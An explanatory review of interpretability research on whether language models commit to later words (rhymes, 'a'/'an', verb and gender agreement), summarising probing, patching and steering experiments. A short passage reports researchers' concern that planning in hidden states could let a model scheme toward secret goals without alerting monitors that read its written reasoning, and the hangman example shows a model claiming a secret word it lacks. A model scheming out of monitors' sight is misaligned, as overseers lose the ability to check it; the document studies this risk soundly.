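# Do Language Models Choose a Later Word Before Writing the Text That Leads to It?

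## What it means for a model to commit to a later word

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It then writes one token at a time and cannot go back to change one. Some writing seems to require looking further ahead. "An" is right only if the next word begins with a vowel sound, the second line of a couplet must end in a rhyme, and a sentence that must end on a given word has to be built so that the word fits. Models often get these things right, so researchers have asked whether a model chooses the later word first and builds the text towards it, or keeps writing and finds a fitting word when it reaches that position.

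### How a line gets written

A model computes a list of numbers for every token in the text so far and updates that list at each layer. The list at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) uses Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each hidden state. Within a layer, attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and another component processes each position separately. The model uses the final hidden state at the latest position to compute the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

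A sampling rule then picks one token. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can give many different texts. Under either rule, the model adds the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used both rules on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used greedy sampling for the line whose computation they traced, and drew 500 random samples per experiment to estimate how often a line ended on each word.

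The later word does not appear in the output until the sampling rule picks it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reproduces a game in which GPT-5.1, a model from OpenAI, plays host, announces that it has a secret five-letter word and rules out the letter A. When pressed to be honest, it replies that it has no real word and keeps none unless it writes one into the conversation. That reply is weak evidence by itself, because models describe their own workings badly. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku says it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but Lindsey and colleagues traced a different computation, in which the model estimates the total and separately calculates the last digit.

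Behavior is a better guide to whether a model has made a choice. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) asked 17 models to hold a number without stating it, then asked them whether various guesses were correct. Most of the models overwhelmingly answered "No" whatever the guess, although a model that had stored a number would have to say "Yes" to one of them. The researchers infer that the models estimate how likely a guess is to be right in general and don't consult a stored choice.

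The two games show that a model can behave as if it were holding back a word when it has none. They don't show that a model is unable to hold one back. Attention can draw on the hidden states of earlier positions while they remain in the model's context, so a word could be represented in the hidden state at the end of one line and affect the whole next line without appearing in the text.

### Commitment, expectation and improvisation

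The standard example is a couplet from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The cue is "grab it", which sets the rhyme constraint, and the target word is "rabbit", which has to satisfy it. The lead-up is the six words between them, from "His" to "starving".

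Improvisation would mean that the model wrote those six words without regard to rhyme and chose a fitting word only at the seventh position. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines improvisation using this same couplet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team expected to show that Claude improvised its rhymes, but found that it planned them.

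Commitment would mean that the model settled on "rabbit", or on a narrow class of words such as those that rhyme with "grab it", before writing "His", and then chose the words in between to lead to it. The model would have written the comparison ("like a starving") because "rabbit" was to follow. The lookahead distance is the number of tokens from the first choice that the target word influenced to the target itself. Counting one token per word, the distance is three if that first choice was "like" and six if it was "His".

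Expectation is the easiest of these to mistake for commitment. It is a spread of probability over possible later words, with none yet settled. Every model implies one, simply by the arithmetic of sampling:

P("rabbit" ends the line) = the sum, over all possible lead-ups, of P(lead-up) × P("rabbit" given that lead-up)

Suppose that 60 of 100 randomly sampled second lines end on "rabbit". The implied probability is then about 0.6, but it would also be about 0.6 for a model that improvised every word, if words about hunger and carrots usually lead to "rabbit". The formula doesn't require the model to compute that probability in advance. Under greedy sampling, the prompt alone determines the whole line, including "rabbit", yet the choice of earlier words may still not have depended on "rabbit". So being able to predict the last word doesn't show whether the model committed to it.

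The distinction between commitment and expectation is not always sharp. Lindsey and colleagues found internal signs of both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. One could call that a commitment to a narrow class or an expectation limited to very few words. The label matters less than whether the lead-up depends on which of the two words the model chooses, which experiments can test.

### Forward and backward planning

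Commitment has two parts, which two papers from 2026 define separately. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use "forward planning" to mean forming, at an earlier position, a representation that encodes properties of a later goal token. "Backward planning" means using that representation to produce the tokens in between. They call planning successful if the representation helps cause the goal token and the tokens in between make that token more likely.

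*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning in causal terms. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to output a specific word or concept two or more tokens later. That representation must also cause the model to produce a context that "licenses" the word, meaning one in which the word fits.

Hanna and Ameisen's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", shows why the second condition is needed. At the word "Texas", a model may already hold a representation of Austin, and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. The model then meets the condition for forward planning. But the lead-up is only the word "is", which a model can predict after "The capital of Texas" without representing which city comes next, so removing the representation of Austin would leave "is" unchanged. Hanna and Ameisen do not count this as planning,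 which seems right, because otherwise a great deal of ordinary prediction would qualify, including that of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6, whose future output anyone can foresee.

Nainani and colleagues use a stricter definition in one respect. When researchers suppress the representation of the later word, the next token must change, at least one more token before the target must change, and the target must disappear. Taken literally, this excludes "an accountant", because no token comes between the article and the noun. Hanna and Ameisen count that case as simple planning. Researchers disagree about which models plan partly because they use different definitions like these.

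Jacopin uses "commitment" for a choice the model makes at the last token of the prompt. In his worked example, only the final word of a four-line poem is missing, so the model makes the choice early in its layers but immediately before writing the word, with no text in between for the choice to shape. In a note added in July 2026, he reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in the two small models he studied.

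### What counts as evidence

The weakest evidence that a model has committed to a later word is that its output meets the constraint. Given the carrot line, Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes well enough, but Nainani and colleagues found no sign of planning behind it. A rhyme proves little because the model can still attend to the cue when it reaches the rhyming word. A correct "an" proves somewhat more, since the article comes before the noun. But a model could write "an" for some other reason and then choose a noun that starts with a vowel sound and suits the sentence.

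A stronger grade of evidence adds behavioral controls that make improvisation an unlikely explanation, and these don't require access to the model's internals. Researchers can stop a line partway, at "His hunger was like a", and sample many continuations to see how early the ending becomes predictable. They can force a different prefix, such as "a" where the model was about to write "an accountant", and see whether it still writes "accountant". They can also remove the first line and test whether the endings still fit the rhyme more often than chance, as in the regeneration test of Maar and colleagues. An improvised lead-up should not favor the rhyme once the cue is gone.

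Each control is incomplete. If the model still writes a noun after the wrong article, it strongly expected that noun, but this does not show that the expectation would have led it to write the right article. The text leading up to a word can also point to that word because both come from the same subject. For example, a line about grabbing a carrot makes a line about hunger more likely, and hunger next to a carrot suggests a rabbit whether or not anything has to rhyme.

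To establish the strongest grade, researchers change a hidden state before the lead-up begins and observe that both the target word and the lead-up change to match.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the last word of the coming line, from a hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen had models continue children's stories with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. The probe did well with Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 where 1 is perfect. They then replaced everything the model had computed at that token with the values from a prompt that had led to another animal. The other animal appeared in fewer than one in ten cases across the models they tried. The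 words leading up to the animal also gave no evidence that the model had chosen it in advance. For example, one story continued with "a small, curious fox", but that description fits many other animals.

That replacement is called activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. In steering, a related method, they add a vector to a hidden state instead of replacing the whole state. To change a line from one rhyme to another, Maar and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states for first lines with each rhyme, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token.

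Features allow finer interventions. The numbers in a hidden state mix many concepts, so researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Each entry in the list is a feature. Ideally it responds to one concept, which researchers identify from the texts that activate it most. A "rabbit" feature that is active before the model has written "rabbit" is a candidate planning feature, and researchers can scale it up or down by steering. The method doesn't capture all of the model's internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the coming rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned in the rest or their tool had missed the plan.

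In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) say a position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. They call the position a "causally active planning site" only if patching it redirects the output to another rhyme. In most of the models they tested, the end of the first line met the first condition but not the second. They suggest that attention may copy information about the rhyme word into the line break, where nothing later in the computation uses it.

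Patching the hidden state at the cue word effectively gives the model a different cue. Even an improvising model would then rhyme with the new cue, because it attends to that position when it reaches the rhyme. A changed ending is therefore evidence of forward planning at most. The lead-up has to change too, and in a way that suits the new ending, because any strong enough change to a hidden state will alter some words. Nainani and colleagues do not label cases where steering produces nonsense, and Hanna and Ameisen repeated their interventions with randomly chosen features to check that an arbitrary disturbance did not have the same effect. In the carrot couplet, suppressing "rabbit" gave "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the comparison that had led up to "rabbit" disappeared too.

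### Why the model must not reason first

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, sometimes where the user cannot see it. That spoils this kind of test, because once a model has written "I could end on rabbit" in its reasoning, the target is in the text and attention can carry it forward like any other earlier word. The model has then chosen its rhyme in writing, even if the finished line leads up to it. For the same reason, Nainani and colleagues give no verdict when the target already appears in the prompt. Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit if it is part of the model's output and implicit if it exists only in hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen worked with Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba that can reason before answering. They turned the reasoning off with an instruction in the prompt and, in some runs, by starting the model's reply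 with an empty reasoning block.

The distinction between written and unwritten plans also explains the safety interest in planning. In this literature, a model schemes when it works towards a secret goal, and researchers have caught models scheming by reading their written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen worry that planning in hidden states could let a model scheme "without alerting external monitors". Nainani and colleagues are similarly motivated by the concern that hidden planning could help models pursue unintended goals or conceal their reasoning. Ma and Rui add that evaluating only outputs may underestimate how much models plan.

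Holding a rhyme word for six tokens is far from having a secret goal. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they argue for monitoring planning ability because it grows with model size.

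## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

The choice between "a" and "an" is the shortest test of whether a model looks ahead, because the right form depends on the sound of the next word, which isn't in the text yet. The rule follows sound rather than spelling, so "an hour" and "a university" are both correct. The next word may be an adjective rather than the noun, so "an accountant" becomes "a certified accountant".

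Hanna and Ameisen use the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 continues with "an accountant". The target word is "accountant", and the lead-up is the single word "an".

### What a correct article requires

Suppose that a model is about to write an article. If its probabilities are consistent with one another, then

P("an") = the sum of P(w) over all words w that begin with a vowel sound

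where P(w) is the probability that w will be the word after the article. Take some invented numbers for the prompt about financial records: "accountant" has a probability of 0.55, "auditor" 0.15 and "bookkeeper" 0.30. Then P("an") is 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70, and P("a") is 0.30. Under greedy sampling the model writes "an" every time, although it gives "accountant" only slightly better than even odds.

Once "an" is in the text, it rules out "bookkeeper" and scales up the probabilities of the other two nouns, so "accountant" rises to 0.55 / 0.70, or about 0.79.

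| Noun | Before the article | After "an" | After "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0 |
| auditor | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0 |
| bookkeeper | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

So a model can write a correct article and a matching noun with only an expectation of which noun will follow. A model that commits instead draws a noun at random from the same three, then writes the article that fits. It writes "an accountant" 55% of the time. The model with only an expectation writes "an" 70% of the time and follows it with "accountant" in 79% of those cases, which also comes to 55%. Under random sampling, the two models produce the same texts equally often, so we couldn't tell them apart from any amount of output.

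Greedy sampling can distinguish a model that chooses the most probable noun first from one that adds up the probabilities of the nouns that follow each article, if the two methods favor different articles. Suppose that "bookkeeper" has a probability of 0.40, "accountant" 0.35 and "auditor" 0.25. The first model writes "a bookkeeper", while the second gets 0.60 for "an" and writes "an accountant". Researchers have mostly used contexts with one likely noun, where both models would write the same article.

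The formula also doesn't specify how a model computes P("an"). Training rewards the model for giving "an" the right probability, regardless of how the model computes it. A model could learn that "an" is common after descriptions of financial work without representing any noun. To rule that out, researchers have to show that a representation of the noun affects the choice of article.

### Forcing the other article

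In the invented example, a control forces "a" into the prompt, so "bookkeeper" is the only noun that fits. A model that follows the grammar switches to it. If the model writes "a accountant" instead, it has kept its noun even though the article doesn't fit.

Language models often change their choice of noun to fit the article before it. BERT, an early Google model, fills in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. *What BERT is not* (2019) lists its five best guesses after "A hammer is a" as hammer, tool, weapon, nail and device. After "A hammer is an", all five are different, namely object, instrument, axe, implement and explosive.

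Hanna and Ameisen ran the control on Qwen-3. When given the right article, models with more than 4 billion parameters wrote the intended noun over 80% of the time. When given the wrong one, the best models still wrote it in 30 to 40% of cases. This sometimes happened after a wrong "a" and sometimes after a wrong "an". Since a model could write any word after the article, Hanna and Ameisen take this as a sign that models sometimes plan for a noun strongly enough to override the article.

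The result has a simpler explanation, though that reading is also possible. When the model reaches the noun, attention can still draw on the description of someone who handles financial records. The model may produce "accountant" at that point because the word fits the meaning so well, even if the model had not chosen it earlier. A model whose predictions depended little on grammar would do very well on this measure. The opposite result is just as hard to interpret, because a model that had chosen "accountant" might switch to another noun after reading "a". The control therefore doesn't show whether the noun influenced the article.

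### The "an" neuron in GPT-2

Miller and Neo (2023) made an early attempt to answer this by examining a model's internals in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. They studied GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but had trouble finding prompts for which its most probable next token was "an", so they switched from the smallest version to GPT-2 Large.

The project page *We Discovered An Neuron* describes patching the activation of one neuron at a time and recording how much each patch raised the score of "an". A single neuron was largely responsible for the increase. Its weights also correspond to the embedding of "an", the list of numbers that represents that token in the model, so the neuron raises the score of "an" whenever it is active.

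Miller and Neo wrote that they still had no full answer to how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The neuron is the last step of the process, and finding it doesn't explain what activates it. The cause could be a representation of the coming noun or just the kind of sentence in which "an" is common.

### Nouns that raise the probability of "an"

To look for the earlier step, Hanna and Ameisen used descriptions of 108 professions and 350 concrete nouns. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the descriptions, and the researchers filtered and corrected them by hand. Of the 458 target nouns, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". The researchers placed one finished example from the same collection before each description, because the description alone didn't lead the models to write an article. For example, a prompt might contain a sentence ending in "a therapist", followed by "Someone who heals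 sick pets is". The models continued the text without reasoning first.

A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time on this collection. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall separately for each article, meaning how often the model writes that article when the noun takes it.

| Qwen-3 version | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | above 0.8 | 0 (always "a") |
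| 4B and 8B | above 0.8 | intermediate, rising with size |
| 14B | above 0.8 | above 0.8 |

Alibaba had trained these versions further to follow instructions. The base versions, without that training, did slightly better on "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upward, perhaps because the task resembles the ordinary text they learned from. Even the small models wrote the intended noun fairly often when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article. So they didn't fail simply because they didn't know the noun, although the article itself is a useful clue to it.

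The researchers examined the models' hidden state at "is", the last word of the prompt, where the model chooses the article. In the 14B model, they found features there for the coming noun, such as one for accounting. These features activate others that raise the probability of "accountant" or of its first piece, "acc". Those in turn activate features that raise the probability of "an". The noun features seem to represent the word in general and to have no special role in planning.

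To test whether these features affect the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen automatically selected features that were active at "is" and either raised the probability of the target noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most. When a model had chosen the right article, setting these features to zero lowered that article's probability, but only for nouns that take "an". When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying the features by five made the right one much more probable for nouns that take "an", but had almost no effect for nouns that take "a".

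Randomly chosen features served as a comparison. Setting them to zero occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them never gave the same boost.

The difference between the two articles follows from how common "a" is. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model gives one vowel-initial noun a probability p and spreads the rest over many other words, one in five of which begins with a vowel sound. Then

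P("an") = p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

which exceeds one half only if p is above 0.375. A noun that takes "a" faces no such threshold, because "a" is the more probable article even when p is zero. The model needs information about the noun to write "an" and can write "a" by default. A correct "a" is therefore poor evidence of looking ahead, and nearly all the evidence in this experiment comes from the 105 nouns that take "an".

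Hanna and Ameisen found further support for this in a separate measurement, which estimated how much of the prompt's total influence on the output passes through the noun features. For nouns that take "an", the share was larger when the model chose correctly than when it failed. For nouns that take "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The share was never large, probably because most of the prompt's influence goes toward predicting that an article comes next, which makes both "a" and "an" more likely.

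Multiplying the features also helped the 4B and 8B models, which otherwise often fail. When these two models missed an "an", they had far fewer noun features active than when they got it right. The 14B model had many active in both cases, and the smallest models seldom had any. The 4B and 8B models seem to have the connection from noun to article but don't activate the noun features strongly or often enough to use that connection reliably.

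### Could "an" come from something other than the noun?

Every feature has an output vector, which raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. The vector for "accountant" might happen to raise the score of "an". Combined with a general mechanism that raises the scores of both articles where one is needed, this would be enough to make the model choose "an". The noun's representation would still cause the article, so the causal definition of planning might still apply, but the model would have no step that works out the article from the noun.

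Hanna and Ameisen tested this by scaling the noun features while holding all other features at their usual values, which left only the direct effect on the output. Setting the noun features to zero then did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those for writing "a" or "an".

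They also injected the noun features into the openings of unrelated children's stories. The noun often appeared in the continuation, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. This supports their answer, since a feature that directly promoted "an" should have produced the article too. It also limits the main finding, because a representation of "accountant" seems to make the model prepare an article only where the sentence already calls for one.

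Another possibility is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit. Models already write many long words in several tokens, and "an" might be the first piece of such a word. Writing "an" would then be no more a sign of planning than writing "acc" at the start of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that similar features help to choose the verb in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is much less plausible. This is a fair point, but it concerns a different construction. The best evidence on articles comes from nouns that were not in the model's training data.

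### Articles for invented words

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) asked whether models memorize the article for each word or apply something like a rule. Allomorphs are different forms of the same element of a language, such as "a" and "an". They studied three instruction-trained models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3 billion) and Gemma 3 (1 billion).

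Kim and Lee began with the embeddings of roughly 9,000 tokens that follow "a" or "an" in English Wikipedia. They trained a classifier to separate tokens that take "an" from those that take "a", using only words whose spelling agrees with their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". They then tested it on exceptions like "hour", "heir" and "university", whose first letter suggests the wrong article. It classified 129 of 132 correctly across the three models. The classifier measures how far each embedding extends along one direction. When Kim and Lee removed that direction from the embeddings, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation, so the information appears to lie along that direction alone.

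Kim and Lee call this a phonological direction, meaning one that encodes sound. But they labeled words by whether "a" or "an" precedes them in Wikipedia, not by recorded pronunciations. When they asked the models directly whether an invented noun begins with a vowel sound, the answers barely depended on the direction. "Takes 'an'" may describe the direction better than "begins with a vowel sound", though the difference doesn't matter for choosing between "a" and "an".

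The invented nouns came from a variant of the "wug test", in which a psychologist asks children for the plural of a made-up word. Kim and Lee made up embeddings instead of spellings. They drew 500 random embeddings that statistically resemble those of real words, removed the part that lies along the sound direction, and put back a chosen amount α:

invented embedding = random embedding without its sound component + α × sound direction

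They assigned each result to an unused token and asked the model to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a" followed by that token. The Chinese doesn't indicate which English article to use. With α at the average for consonant-initial words, the model used "a" before almost all of the invented nouns. When they changed only α, to the average for vowel-initial words, it used "an" before most of them.

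A model can't have stored a phrase containing a token it never saw in training, so stored phrases can't fully explain how models choose articles. But the test doesn't show whether models look ahead. The invented noun is already in the Chinese sentence, so the model can attend to it before writing the article and doesn't need to anticipate it.

### Reading the next word before the article

For that, Kim and Lee turned to ordinary Wikipedia sentences, where the word after the article isn't yet in the text. They adapted FutureLens, a method from 2023 for reading later tokens out of one hidden state. Call the position at which the model chooses the article t. The model chooses the following word one position later, at t + 1. Kim and Lee trained a linear map to estimate the later hidden state from the earlier one:

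h(t + 1) ≈ W × h(t) + b

They then fed the estimate into the model's output step, which turns a hidden state into a probability for every token. They counted the estimate as correct if the word that actually followed the article was among the five most probable tokens.

In the late layers, this top-5 agreement peaked at around 90% in all three models, well above the result for randomly chosen positions in the same kind of text. The same test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 81.8% before articles and 45.1% at random positions. Much of the agreement would therefore arise anyway, but the hidden state holds much more information about the word after next when the model is about to write an article.

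We would expect a place in the top five if the model represented several possible words, so this result doesn't require it to have chosen one. The map is also a kind of probe, so it can't show by itself that the model uses the information. Kim and Lee therefore added an intervention. Because they had restricted W to rotations and reflections, which can be undone exactly, they could map the sound direction from the later position back to the earlier one. They took 1,000 passages in which a model was about to write "a" and 1,000 in which it was about to write "an". In each hidden state, they replaced the component along that direction with the average for the other article. At the best layer, 84 to 90% of the articles flipped. In the 70B model, 86.1% flipped, and changing "an" to "a" succeeded more often (92.5%) than the reverse (79.7%).

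These flip rates are high, but the flips occur near the end of the computation. In the 70B model, the figure comes from layer 78 of 80, and the effect appears later than the forecast of the next word. By the last layers, the hidden state has to encode the article the model is about to write. A component that separates "a" passages from "an" passages might therefore change the article directly, without involving any forecast. Kim and Lee counted articles and not the words after them, so the flip rates don't show whether a forecast was involved. They acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism through an added map and haven't identified the exact computation.

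Kim and Lee's results and Hanna and Ameisen's partly support each other. Hanna and Ameisen chose features because they represent a particular noun, and found that the article depends on them. Kim and Lee identified the property of the next word that determines the article, and found a forecast of that word in a much wider range of text.

### Why small models succeed in one experiment and fail in another

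Kim and Lee's models have between 1 and 3 billion parameters, except in the 70B replication. Qwen-3 1.7B is within that range, but it never wrote "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's test. The models come from different families, which may explain some of the gap between the results, but differences between the experiments explain much of it.

The main difference is the choice of examples. Hanna and Ameisen scored every description, while Kim and Lee kept only passages that the model predicted correctly. For each of the small models, Kim and Lee collected 100,000 Wikipedia passages, half with "a" and half with "an", in which the model's most probable token was the article in the text and its most probable token after that was the actual next word. Even a model that missed "an" nine times out of ten could supply 50,000 successes from a source as large as Wikipedia. Their experiment therefore shows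 how small models choose "an" when they get it right, but not how often they do.

The prompts also differ in difficulty. A Wikipedia passage gives the model the previous sentence and the start of the current one, and the filter favors words that are easy to predict. Some of these words probably belong to stock phrases like "an example of", and it is hard to rule out that the model stores such phrases as units. In Hanna and Ameisen's prompts, the model has to work out a noun from a definition. Their finished example may add to the difficulty when the noun takes "an". They drew the example at random from a collection in which 77% of nouns take "a", so it would usually show the wrong article.

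"A" is more common than "an", which affects some of the experiments more than others. Among the words that Kim and Lee classified, about four take "a" for every one that takes "an". Even with their invented nouns, the preference for "a" at the consonant end of the scale was stronger than the preference for "an" at the vowel end. But their forecasting and steering experiments used equal numbers of the two articles, and in every "an" passage the model had already chosen "an" despite its preference for "a". In Hanna and Ameisen's test, a small model that only weakly predicted "accountant" would fall short of the threshold and write "a" every time. Writing "a" therefore doesn't show that the model predicted no noun, though the lack of active noun features in the smallest models suggests that any prediction was weak.

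### Changing the answer at the end of a question

Maar and colleagues tested the same choice in answers to questions, using 23 models from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They paired ten nouns that begin with a vowel sound with ten nouns of the same type that don't, such as "eye" with "heart", "elephant" with "whale", and "airport" with "hospital". Steering in both directions gave 20 ordered pairs. Every prompt opened with two finished examples, one answered "a bicycle" and the other "an airplane", so the examples favored neither article.

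For each noun, they computed the steering vectors from 13 questions and tested them on another 5. All of these questions point strongly to the noun without containing it. Another 7 questions per pair could be answered with either noun, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for "elephant" and "whale". They applied the vector to one token around the end of the question, at whichever position and layer worked best for that model.

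In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that takes "a" made "a" more frequent and "an" less frequent, and steering the other way had the opposite effect. The target nouns also became more frequent, but on questions that pointed strongly to the other noun, they appeared much less often than when a question asked for them directly. Steering worked better on the neutral questions, especially in instruction-trained models. Maar and colleagues conclude that models probably spread information about the answer over several positions and layers, so changing one of them isn't enough when the question points strongly to one noun.

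This extends the finding to many more models, including small ones, though the conditions favored the small models. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three smaller models had answered correctly. They also looked for a shift in how often each article appeared, which a model can show even if it still uses "a" more often overall.

It is less certain what the vector changes. It is the average difference between hidden states for questions about, say, eyes and questions about hearts, so it carries the subject of the question along with any planned answer. Adding it may be much like asking a slightly different question, after which the model picks an article and a noun as usual. The article would then match the answer that is now most likely, whether or not the model has already chosen one.

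### How far ahead the article looks

The lookahead distance here is one token under the definition used for the couplets, because the article is the first choice that the noun influences and the noun comes right after it. Hanna and Ameisen found the features for "accountant" at "is", the token where the model computes the article. The noun is two tokens after "is", so the case meets their requirement of two or more tokens only when the count starts there.

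In the question-answering experiment, Maar and colleagues changed the hidden state at the end of the question. A line break and the word "Answer:" came between that point and the article, and both were part of the prompt, so the model didn't choose them. The experiment shows that information about an answer can be available several tokens early, but the model used it to choose only one word before the noun, the article.

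Choosing the article also requires very little information about the noun. A model that gave similar probabilities to "accountant", "auditor" and "actuary" could still write "an" with complete confidence, because only the first sound matters. Writing "an" leaves thousands of possible next words. The features that Hanna and Ameisen found are more specific, since they represent individual nouns, but strengthening "accountant" would also raise P("an") in a model that merely expected that noun. The interventions establish that a likely noun can influence the word immediately before it, and that the larger Qwen-3 models use this to write "an" where "a" would be the usual choice.

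## Verbs, genders and classifiers that must agree with a later word

Other words besides "a" and "an" depend on a word that comes later. In English, the choice between "there is" and "there are" depends on whether the noun that follows is singular or plural. In Spanish, the form of an article depends on the gender of its noun. Chinese speakers put a classifier, or counting word, between a number and a noun, and the noun determines which classifiers are suitable. Each of these can be used to test a model in the same way as "a" and "an", but the model needs different knowledge to pass.

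### A verb that depends on a subtraction

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models short sums about animals, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1". The target is "1" and the lead-up is "is". To get the verb right, the model has to work out, before it writes the number, that only one dog remains.

They used a program to generate 360 such problems with ten animals and the numbers from 1 to 9. There are 36 ways to subtract a smaller one of these numbers from a larger one, and 8 of them leave 1. If the program used every pair once with every animal, 80 of the problems (22%) need "is". "Are" is therefore the default, much as "a" is for articles. The researchers asked each model to repeat the problem and complete it, and they supplied its reply up to "Now, there", so the first word the model chose was the verb.

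All the models could write "are" when it was right. When the answer was 1, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed to write "is", and the one with 4 billion scored just below chance. The models with 8 billion or more parameters made no mistakes.

Hanna and Ameisen found features in the models' hidden states for the number 1 that activate features promoting "is". Features for 2 and 3 were less common, and those for larger numbers were rarer still. They couldn't tell whether the models lack such features or their transcoders had missed them. A model may also not need to represent 6 here if it only has to distinguish one from more than one.

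Setting the number features to zero made "is" less probable where it was correct, and multiplying them made it more probable where the model had failed. Neither change had much effect on problems that need "are". Changing randomly chosen features had little effect on either verb.

### Not knowing the number and not using it

A model that writes "there are" before "1" may be unable to do the subtraction, or it may be able to do it but fail to use the result when choosing the verb. To tell these cases apart, Hanna and Ameisen put the verb into the text themselves and looked at the number that followed.

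When given the correct verb, every model wrote the correct number. For problems with the answer 1, this is weak evidence that the models could subtract, because "is" already implies the answer. But the small models still wrote "1" after a forced "are", producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain why they fail to write "is".

But this doesn't show that they had computed the number before choosing the verb. The problem is still in the model's context after the verb, so the model can do the whole subtraction when it reaches the position of the number. If the number doesn't affect the verb, the model may not have computed it yet, or it may have computed it but not used it to choose the verb.

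Only models below 8 billion parameters fail on "is", so the improvement from multiplying the number features in the feature experiments must have come from them. Multiplying a feature by five does nothing if its value is zero, so at least some of these small models must have had number features active before the verb, but the features' connection to "is" was too weak to overcome the preference for "are".

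The two largest versions that Hanna and Ameisen tested, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, by contrast often changed the number to fit a wrong verb. After a wrong "is", they tended to write "1" even when more animals remained. In the corresponding test with articles, the researchers took it as a sign of strong planning when a model kept its noun after the wrong article. But with verbs, the models that kept their number most consistently were the ones that couldn't choose the verb. Keeping the target after a wrong lead-up can simply mean that agreement has little effect on what a model writes.

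### Changing the answer in Gemma 3 27B

Maar and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, the strongest model in their study, on a similar problem. A typical prompt was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", followed by "Answer: Now there", which the model should continue with "are 3". They wrote 40 questions with the answer 1 and 40 with the answer 3. From each set, they used 30 questions to compute the steering vectors and 10 to test them. Without steering, the model chose the right verb 97.5% of the time when the answer was 1 and every time when it was 3.

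They then added the steering vector at the question mark, several tokens before the verb.

| Correct answer | Steered towards | New verb | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "are 3" | 52.8% | 0% |
| 3 | "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |

The first row is poor evidence of planning because the verb changed but the number never became 3. The vector may just have weakened the information that only one thing remained, so the model defaulted to "are".

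The second row is more interesting, though the effect is small and varied a lot between questions. For the question about the keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. With ten test questions, one result of that size would account for nearly all of the 9.4% average.

After the model was steered to write "is", it might have written "1" only because the number had to agree with the verb. Maar and colleagues checked this by adding "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". The steering vector must therefore have affected the number in some way other than through the verb. Maar and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the model represents the answer and uses it to choose the verb.

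That is possible, but as in the article experiment, the vector might have the same effect as slightly changing the question, for example by making 7 and 4 closer together. The model could then work out the verb and the number separately. Ruling this out would require changing the model's representation of the answer without changing its representation of the question.

The control also complicates the comparison with Qwen-3. Gemma 3 27B nearly always chooses the right verb, yet a wrong "is" did not change the number it chose, just as a wrong "are" did not change the number the small Qwen-3 models chose. So a model can keep its number after a wrong verb whether or not it is good at choosing verbs.

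The lookahead distance in this result is one token, as with "an", because the verb is the only word the model chooses before the number. Maar and colleagues, however, describe the result as planning "multiple tokens ahead".

### Spanish articles and the gender of the noun

For Spanish, Hanna and Ameisen used descriptions of 411 objects and animals, 223 whose names take the masculine article "el" and 188 whose names take the feminine "la". One description is "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is"), which should continue with "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). As in the English version, each prompt began with one finished example.

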